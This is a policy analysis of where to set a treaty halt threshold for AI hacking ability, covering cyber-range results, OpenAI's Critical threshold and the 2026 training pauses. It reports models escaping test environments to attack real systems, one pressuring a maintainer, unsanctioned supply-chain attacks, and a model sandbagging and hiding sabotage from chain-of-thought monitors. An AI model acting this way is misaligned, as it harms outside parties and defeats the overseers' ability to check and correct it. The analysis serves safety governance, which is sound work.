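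This is a good argument against halting at novice uplift, but it doesn't show that autonomous attack comes early enough. One solution is to keep autonomy as the ability that triggers the halt but test for it on an easier target. Test results from 2026 suggest how much earlier the halt could then come. In April, AISI reported that a model had for the first time completed a whole attack on a weakly defended simulated network. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and on 1 December AISI reported that Astra had beaten a hardened network. If the April result had triggered a halt that bound every developer, it would have come about five months before Astra's release, whereas waiting for the hardened network would have put the halt three months after it.

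### What models have done on cyber ranges

The weakly defended network is part of The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to go from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In a later round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in power stations and factories.

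A small improvement in reliability can make a large difference to how often a model finishes. Anterola and colleagues treat the chance of completing an attack as the product of the chances of completing each step. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, a model that finishes 3 runs in 10 would succeed at about 96.3 percent of steps, and one that finishes 6 in 10 would succeed at about 98.4 percent. So a gain of two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks. A government that tracked only how well models do on single steps might see very little change just before they become able to finish. (With only ten runs each, the gap between these two models could be due to chance.)

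Zero Energy is much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, administrators and researchers (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models started with a network connection but no account, and AISI told them only their goal, which was administrative control of the research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run but one, which an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. The National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's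 offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

Astra's success was less complete in tests by other organisations. CyScenarioBench consists of ten long attack scenarios in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Despite this improvement, an attacker who used Astra on such scenarios would still fail about two times in five.

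The lowest scores come from *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in China. It tested six AI systems on breaking into web applications and on spreading through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex program, solved 16.1 percent of the web tasks and 31.7 percent of the network tasks. The systems missed hidden entry points, got inconsistent results when they repeated a task, and lost track during longer chains of steps. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* concludes that such systems are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". That was a fair judgement of GPT-5.5, but the Astra models are newer and considerably stronger.

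### What the ranges leave out

Ranges such as The Last Ones begin once the attacker has access to the network. According to AISI, they have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model can therefore set off any number of alerts without consequence. In a real company, the same alerts might lead the security team to disconnect the compromised machine within minutes.

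Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI to respond to an intrusion. Zorz lists several other things that made it easier to attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well on simulated machines, and the patches dated from before September 2026. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach protected systems without first compromising the machines meant to stand in the way. It's hard to know how much this mistake mattered, since AISI doesn't report how the models would have done without it. It did not make the task trivial, because GPT-5.6 Sol still failed.

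Some omissions might make a range harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy has no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that large organisations accumulate. It also has none of the cloud services that most companies now use, which could help or hinder an attacker.

The little evidence on stealth suggests that it has improved more slowly than other attack skills. In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent, although GPT-6 Astra was far better at almost everything else. Some of the Fudan ranges contained *honeypots*, decoy systems that reveal an attacker who touches them. Liu and colleagues found that models set them off and left other warning signs, though the models also altered their attacks to get past some defences. An attacker who wants to turn off the power may not need to stay hidden for long.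 GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours on Zero Energy, which would give an alert security team a fair chance of catching it, but an attack that long could easily go unnoticed at a company whose staff were away for the weekend.

These gaps matter a lot for a halt threshold that refers to hardened targets. The ranges show that models can carry out whole intrusions without help, but they are weak evidence of how models would perform against active defenders. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges, and a result from one of these would be far more informative than another perfect score on an undefended network.

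### A scale of human direction

The phrase "without human direction" can exclude very different amounts of human involvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), people who use AI agents to look for software flaws usually steer the research, contribute ideas, point the agent at a part of the software they know, and redirect it when it gets stuck. Other people only approve what an agent proposes, or give it a target and leave. The table orders these roles by how much the attack depends on the person's skill.

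| What the person does | What is missing if the person leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies ideas | Part of the method | The Fudan tests in which systems received hints |
| Rescues a stuck run | The ability to recover from some failures | RAND's test of Claude Code, where a person intervened when processes hung |
| Approves steps | Permission to continue | The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 |
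| Chooses the target and the goal | The decision to attack | AISI's Zero Energy runs |
| Supervises for safety only | A way to stop the run | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on a browser and an operating system, after experts had set the goal |
| Never asked for the attack | Nothing | The Hugging Face and AISI incidents of July 2026 |

One person can have several of these roles. Whoever supplies ideas has usually chosen the target as well.

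The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how little a person may need to do. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to spy on organisations around the world. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, calls it the first large campaign of its kind conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a target to breaking in.

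A strict rule would place that campaign below the threshold, because people still approved the important steps. But those approvals barely limit how many campaigns one person can run. If a campaign needs six decisions and each takes ten minutes, one operator can handle eight campaigns in a working day. Keeping the decisions also let the group avoid targets that were too risky or of too little interest. A spy agency might well want people to approve steps even when its model could run without them.

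Booz Allen Hamilton also mentions a campaign in August 2026 in which suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. The consultancy concludes that AI can now carry out much of an intrusion while people step in only at critical points. This conclusion calls for some caution because the firm sells cyber services to the American government and urges more spending on them, but it fits Anthropic's account.

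OpenAI's tests of Astra allowed less human help. OpenAI told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. Its experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer knowledge or ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. It produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours and one on the browser after 29.

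The experts then found that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Whether this counts as human direction depends on how strictly one reads the rule. They didn't tell Astra how to do this, but without their request the run would have ended with an attack that didn't work on the real product. Since the mistake was theirs, it makes sense to count the last 12 hours as a new run with a new goal. The tests also covered only finding and exploiting flaws. Astra did not have to move through a company's network afterwards, so the tests are evidence of autonomous work on one part of an intrusion.

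### Attacks that nobody asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks on test machines. The agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Booz Allen Hamilton says a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into a live network. People had asked the agents to hack, but the intended targets were the benchmark's test machines. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some training afterwards, and it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

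AISI had its own incident in the same month, while comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside the range and pressured its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

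Martin reports that over the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means. A model therefore doesn't need elite skill to attack a real target unasked while carrying out a task. This strengthens the objection that autonomous attack on hardened targets comes too late as a threshold, since the unasked attacks began with models below that level. But these intrusions did far less damage than would justify a worldwide halt. They happened in tests that gave models hacking tasks and, in AISI's case, had the safeguards off and the internet connected. Better isolation would probably have prevented many of them.

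The July incidents also don't fit a definition that starts from a goal set by a person. Someone gave each model a task, but nobody chose the victim. If a halt threshold covers only attacks that a person orders, a developer could argue that an attack on a power company doesn't count because nobody ordered it. An agreement should count attacks whether or not a person chose the target.

### Four ways to draw the line

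OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold lets a person give the model a high-level goal at the start, but it doesn't specify whether the attack still counts if the person answers a question six hours later. States could make the rule more precise in at least four ways.

They could measure the *share of steps* that the AI carries out. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent for the espionage campaign is an example. This measure gives a quick impression of how the work was divided, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as a step. Scanning a thousand machines could be one step or a thousand, and counting each machine separately makes almost any attack look autonomous.

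Even with an agreed list of steps, the share done by the AI would not show how much one human contribution can matter. If we again assume that all 32 steps are equally hard, the model that finishes The Last Ones in 3 runs out of 10 would finish about 67 percent of runs if an expert could complete one failed step per run. In the runs it finishes, the AI still does at least 31 of the 32 steps, or 97 percent. A rule that called an attack autonomous when the AI did 95 percent of the steps would therefore count all these runs as autonomous, even though the expert more than doubled the model's chance of success.

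Counting the *number of decisions* people make comes closer to measuring what limits an attacker, because each decision takes some of an operator's time. But the count is easy to manipulate. A developer that wanted to keep training could have its model ask for permission 50 times per attack and have an employee approve every request without thinking. The rule would also count a choice between two exploits, which takes expertise, the same as a routine approval.

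Testers can read *hours without input* from a log, but a limit based on this figure penalises the wrong models. GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra to solve Zero Energy, so a limit set between their times would apply to the older, slower model but not to the better one. A poor model that ran for a week and made no progress would also exceed the limit unless the rule required success. Testers could instead use the hours a human expert would need for the same task, which don't change when models get faster, but that figure measures the task's difficulty.

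The best of the four is to ask *whether removing the person changes the outcome*. Testers run the same attack with and without an expert's help and compare the success rates. The Fudan study comes close to this. Liu and colleagues first gave each system only a starting address, then repeated the tasks with hints, which on the web tasks included the location and type of the flaws. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1 to 33.0 percent on web tasks and from 31.7 to 46.3 percent on network tasks. Somebody who knew the target could therefore about double the number of successful web attacks, so GPT-5.5 still depended heavily on human ideas for that work. On Zero Energy, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time without help, so an expert could have made its runs faster or cheaper but could not have improved the success rate.

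This comparison can also identify sham approvals. Testers can replace the human approver with a program that automatically approves every step. If the attack succeeds as often as before, the approvals contributed nothing and the model was already autonomous. Testers could do the same on a simulated network to find out whether the espionage group's few decisions were necessary or only prudent.

Comparing a model's attacks with and without a human helper needs two additions to work as a threshold. The rule has to require a minimum success rate, because otherwise a weak model that fails both with and without an expert would count as autonomous. It also has to specify a skilled helper, because removing a novice who contributed nothing would make no difference even to a fairly weak model. The method works only in tests, since investigators can't rerun a real intrusion without its operators.

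A treaty clause might let a person name the target and the desired effect, and stop the run at any time. Any other input, including answers to the model's questions, would make the run invalid. A model would cross the threshold if it completed the attack in, say, 8 of 10 valid runs on an agreed cyber range, and if expert help raised its success rate by no more than an agreed margin. Because of the July incidents, the clause should separately count any intrusion into a real system that nobody asked for as evidence of the ability, even if no test has shown it.

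Such a clause would settle most arguments about human direction, but the parties would still have to choose the range. If Zero Energy is hard enough, GPT-6.2 Astra has already crossed the threshold. But the published results don't show that any model has crossed it if the range must have a security team that detects and removes intruders.

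## The case for safeguards in place of a halt: OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at the top level of its cyber scale but still sells it. This is consistent with a position that most leading AI developers hold in some form. On this view, a model with dangerous hacking ability needs strong security, monitoring and limits on who can use it. Its developer should stop work only until those protections are in place, and may then train a more capable model.

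The main reason to prefer safeguards to a halt is that defenders need the same ability as attackers. They have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and often have to write an exploit to show that it matters. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), advanced models should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do. A halt would deny everyone the next model, including defenders, whereas restricted access might give it mainly to defenders. OpenAI tested restricted access on tasks that require a working demonstration of an exploit. Astra completed 2.4 percent of them for ordinary users and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted defenders.

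Supporters also argue that one company's halt would not stop its competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company felt great urgency to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is a good argument against one company halting alone, but a much weaker one against a treaty that also binds its competitors.

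The third reason is that protections can improve along with the models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. On this view, developers should slow down if protections fall behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic applied much the same test that month and reached a different answer, saying that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

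### The halt clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework makes this position a rule by requiring the company to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it has specified a standard for safeguards. OpenAI had not written that standard when it wrote the clause, and the framework's appendix gives examples of protections only for High models.

On a literal reading, then, a halt lasts until OpenAI finishes a document. A separate, stricter rule requires safeguards during development that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. The chief executive, or someone he names, appoints the internal advisers, can decide without them, and makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

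The clause also doesn't specify which development has to stop. It could mean work on the Critical model, training of its successors, or both.

Another passage lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it and stay more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense for a company, since strictly protecting one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. A similar clause in a treaty would let one state's breach loosen the rule for everyone.

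OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after learning that Astra might have reached that threshold.

### What stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed a security failure in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning* (the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release.

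On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal activities that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's parameters, and let other work on the model continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown in Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

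OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company said the larger runs on hold were for future versions of Astra, so this was the closest it came to halting training of more capable models. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

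OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI at first allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked exploit creation, and planned to give trusted users more access later.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply because it had dropped that category from its policy in February. Its pauses came after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, covering the higher-risk *reinforcement learning environments* (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) and some of its cyber testing.

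| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | From July; OpenAI cleared workloads one by one |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August until each activity complied |
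| OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations' cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its own cyber tests of unreleased models | Briefly |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still on hold on 31 August |

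Neither company described a stop to *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Most of the work they did stop was work in which a model might itself break into something, and they aimed to make it safe enough to resume. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* says that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

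### Which half of the threshold Astra met

A model can qualify as Critical through either zero-day exploits or novel end-to-end attacks, and OpenAI did not say which condition Astra had met. The evidence OpenAI published in September, mainly tests on a browser and an operating system, fits the zero-day condition much better.

The evidence has gaps even on that condition. Two targets are few for a rule that requires "many". Irregular, which also tested Astra before release, saw it use zero-days against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI and Irregular probably mean different things by "hardened", and a strict judge could have left Astra at High.

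OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which required extra safeguards and caused some delay. If a Critical rating had meant giving up every stronger model, the company would have had a strong reason to cite Irregular's result and rate Astra lower. A treaty can't rely on developers to rate their models as cautiously once the penalty is a halt.

The September evidence on the other condition came mostly from Irregular's simulated scenarios. The stronger evidence from Zero Energy arrived only on 1 December, when Astra had been on sale for almost three months.

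### Whether the threshold worked

People who think the threshold worked can point to how much OpenAI changed. After 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also encrypted saved versions of Astra and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it.

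The protections against misuse improved too. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of cyber *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them.

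If attempts were independent, a refusal rate of 91.5 percent would give an attacker about even odds of getting through at least once in eight attempts. Real attackers should do considerably worse, because the test used unusually difficult prompts and the refusals are backed by other filters and account bans. But the safety of the release depends on those filters and bans working.

The argument that the threshold failed as a halt relies mainly on the dates. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before the formal rating and released Astra two days after it, 27 days after the first warning. By the time the halt clause would have applied to a confirmed Critical model, OpenAI had judged its safeguards sufficient, so there was nothing left for the clause to stop. This sequence may not have been deliberate, because testing takes time, but a developer could produce it on purpose by delaying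 its rating until its safeguards were ready.

A more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had also followed by November. The Critical threshold therefore triggered safeguards, as the company intended, but it provides hardly any evidence that such a clause would hold back the next model.

### What has emerged since the release

On 28 September the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding that OpenAI's own tests had not led people to expect: GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks during testing, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the tests. AISI asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation, with the model's cyber classifiers off. Another AI model simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk. Some of the attacks were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services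 they rely on.

OpenAI had reported the reverse. In its test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol often went after forbidden targets and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to avoid forbidden targets in that kind of situation without becoming more careful in general. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. The institute had run its simulations before the release, but the public did not see the results until 25 days after it.

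The safeguards against unauthorised attacks partly depend on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring works less well on Astra than on Sol. When OpenAI asked models to control how they wrote their reasoning, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent, among chains of similar length. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage.

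This is a serious problem for the safeguards position, which needs protections to keep up with ability. Astra refuses harmful requests more reliably than its predecessor, but one of the main ways of checking what it is doing has become weaker. A model that can hide its ability in tests could also stay below a threshold that it has really crossed. (OpenAI found this by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and did not find Astra concealing complex reasoning in text that looked innocent.)

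Less is public about people misusing Astra and its successors. Safeguards on American models may have pushed the ARTEX attackers towards Chinese ones, but the Chinese models' low price could also explain the choice. British officials described illegally resold access, which could let buyers avoid customer checks. OpenAI can monitor how customers use Astra, but outsiders generally see the damage from an attack and can't tell which model helped. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards had worked.

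### What a treaty would have to add

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an open letter that seeks something stronger than voluntary pauses. Nolan reports that "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,100 employees of the two companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wants pacing that is predictable and verifiable across all the leading developers.

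A treaty would need a judge from outside the company. OpenAI itself rated Astra, chose the protections and decided they were sufficient. Outside testers might have rated the risk lower or higher than OpenAI did, since Irregular's results made Astra look less capable against hardened targets and AISI's made it look less well behaved. The judge would need to see such results before a developer could resume training or release the model.

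The treaty would also have to cover the time when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed rating. The treaty could require a halt as soon as the judge can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, which would remove any benefit from delaying the rating. Some halts would prove unnecessary, but they could be short.

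States should fix the condition for restarting before any halt begins, because afterwards the country with the leading model will want an easier one. Anthropic did this on a small scale in the spring, when it moved staff to security work and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before going back. A treaty might allow training to restart only after an outside team, given an agreed amount of time and computing, has tried and failed to get the protected model to attack a hardened target. The parties would need to be able to make the test harder as new jailbreaks appear, but making it easier should require everyone's consent.

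They would first have to decide whether safeguards can end a halt. If safeguards can, the treaty would adopt the companies' position but add an independent judge, and a well-prepared developer might stop for only a few weeks. That would improve on the events of 2026, but it wouldn't prevent more capable models. A government that wants to prevent them needs a condition that the developer can't meet by protecting its own model, such as proof that hospitals and power companies can withstand the attacks in question.

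A treaty would also need to define the scope of a halt carefully. OpenAI's smaller training runs continued while its largest was on hold, and on 22 September it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High. A treaty could exempt models like these because they are less capable than the one that triggered the halt. It would still have to specify whether the halt covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and small experiments that prepare for a larger run. If it used OpenAI's phrase "further development", each government could decide for itself which of these had to stop.

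## Which level tracks catastrophic harm

Whether a level of hacking ability tracks catastrophe depends partly on how catastrophe is defined. OpenAI sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The lower threshold in its governance framework follows California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models. That threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft of the bill required more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

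California also counts a cyberattack only if the AI model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a gang used a model to find a flaw in a power company's systems, then carried out the attack itself and did $5 billion of damage. That wouldn't meet the law's test for cyberattacks, although the same damage by an unsupervised model would. The definition therefore favours autonomous attack as the level to worry about, but only because it excludes attacks that people direct. A halt agreement should count the damage whether a person or a model directs the attack.

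OpenAI's definition has a different gap. It doesn't specify whether the hundreds of billions of dollars must come from one event or can build up over a year. Cybercrime may already cost the world about $500 billion a year. If a year's total counted, ordinary cybercrime at that rate would meet the definition every year, so the figure is useful only if it applies to a single attack or to several with a common cause.

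### Average harm and the chance of a disaster

Written out, the formula for yearly harm introduced earlier is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Expected harm is an average over many years, and it can be the same for very different patterns of harm. As an invented example, suppose beginners make ten million attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. Now suppose elite attackers run ten campaigns a year, each with a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is also $2 billion a year.

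The beginners would do very nearly $2 billion of damage every year, because random variation averages out over 100,000 successes. The elite attackers would do no damage in most years, but the chance that at least one of their ten campaigns succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent a year. If a model can run the campaigns by itself and their number grows from ten to a hundred, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, and the average harm rises to $20 billion a year.

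Those percentages hold only if the campaigns are independent, but real campaigns often share an exploit. Suppose the shared exploit works in only one year out of ten, and each campaign in that year has a 20 percent chance of success. Each campaign's average chance of success is still 2 percent, but ten campaigns now produce at least one disaster in about 9 percent of years, and a hundred campaigns in 10 percent.

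| Invented case | Average harm per year | Yearly chance of at least one $10 billion event |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million novice attempts | $2 billion | 0% |
| Ten elite campaigns, independent | $2 billion | 18% |
| A hundred elite campaigns, independent | $20 billion | 87% |
| Ten elite campaigns sharing an exploit | $2 billion | 9% |
| A hundred elite campaigns sharing an exploit | $20 billion | 10% |

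If the campaigns share an exploit, running more of them hardly changes how often disaster strikes but makes each disaster much larger. In the one bad year, a hundred campaigns would succeed about 20 times and cost about $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition. If the campaigns were independent, even half that damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. So the 87 percent figure may greatly overstate how often autonomy would lead to a disaster, and the average doesn't show how bad the worst year could be.

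A government therefore needs at least two figures for each level, the average harm and the chance of an extreme event. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of how developers handle risk, notes that risk managers need not express a risk as a single value and warns against settling too early on simplified scores.

The damage from one successful attack can also spread beyond its target. The US Council of Economic Advisers found that attacks on critical infrastructure companies may do especially large harm to the wider economy. An attack on a power company also affects its customers, so the company's own losses understate the total damage.

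### WannaCry, NotPetya and Colonial Pipeline

Two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, came closest to the case of the shared exploit. Both were *worms*, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without an operator. Both used EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency developed and that later leaked.

WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Estimates of its cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. The American government blamed North Korea, as The Express Tribune reported.

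NotPetya followed a month later, spreading from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company. The White House blamed the Russian military and called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, and the White House put the total at $10 billion.

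The security company ESET said 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because six large foreign companies alone reported losses of about $2.3 billion, more than a fifth of the White House total. ESET may have been counting infected machines instead of financial losses.

Even NotPetya was small by OpenAI's standard. It caused about $10 billion in damage, about ten times California's dollar figure but a twentieth of $200 billion.

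The exploit, EternalBlue, was the hardest part of both attacks to obtain. Programmers have been able to write worms since the 1980s, and neither of these worms needed anything like a model to choose its next step. The attackers didn't have to find the flaw because the NSA already had. Microsoft had also issued a patch before the first attack, so EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day. This suggests that expert-level discovery can lead to a catastrophe even if the discoverer never attacks anyone, because other people can use the exploit once it leaks.

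*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, supports this reading. It identifies "elite exploits" as the main bottleneck to damaging worms. These exploits work on widely used software, spread without any action by a user and give the attacker extensive control of the machine. The ability to develop them made the 2017 attacks possible. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, the extra damage from worms that destroy data could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. This estimate is rough because it draws on historical cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters.

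In May 2021, ransomware attackers got into Colonial Pipeline's network with a leaked password to an old remote-access account that lacked multi-factor authentication. They needed neither an elite exploit nor automatic spread. The company then shut down a pipeline that carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast, and drivers queued for petrol. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, but the shortage must have cost other people considerably more.

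The Colonial attack is the best historical argument for worrying about novices, since a beginner with the right password and some help from an AI could probably have got as far as the attackers did. Ordinary ransomware has caused national trouble in other cases too. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, reports that a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022. It also cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

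A week of petrol queues is still far from a catastrophe. A catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, according to a report by Matthew van der Merwe that GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarises. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a grid so far. An attacker who can break into one electricity company therefore has only a small part of what such an attack requires, and would probably also need either an exploit that works across many companies or a way to attack them all at once.

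### A model of yearly harm

In a July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify the different kinds of attacker. They start from a world without AI in which cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a figure from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* breaks the total into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. The 90 percent confidence interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

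Anterola and colleagues then divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from phishing to national-scale compromise. For each type, they choose a number of attempts, a success rate and a cost per success, so that multiplying the three and adding up the results for all ten types gives $500 billion. They also choose how much AI raises the number of attempts and how often the added attempts succeed, using Claude Mythos Preview with public access as the reference model. The extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. The two least skilled tiers of attacker account for 73 percent of it, and the two most skilled tiers for only $0.25 billion.

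The beginners' share is about 200 times that of the elite, but Anterola and colleagues concede that this dominance of low-skilled attacks is a modelling choice. They assume that AI mainly brings weaker attackers into elite operations, where nearly all of them fail. For attacks with zero-day chains, for example, they set the success rate at 1 percent for these newcomers and 20 percent for existing attackers. These assumptions may have been reasonable for Mythos Preview, but they would not be for a model that had reached expert-level discovery. The result is therefore not strong support for an early threshold, because it can't show which of the three levels is most dangerous.

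Some of the starting values also look wrong. The model assumes twelve attempts a year at national-scale compromise, with a 10 percent success rate and $10 billion of harm from each success. That implies 1.2 attacks of NotPetya's size in an average year, although the White House described NotPetya in 2018 as the costliest attack on record. For corporate intrusions, Anterola and colleagues use a 60 percent success rate, from the cyber range described earlier, but multiplying their estimates for each step gives 8.4 percent. With the lower figure, the estimated extra harm from those intrusions would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

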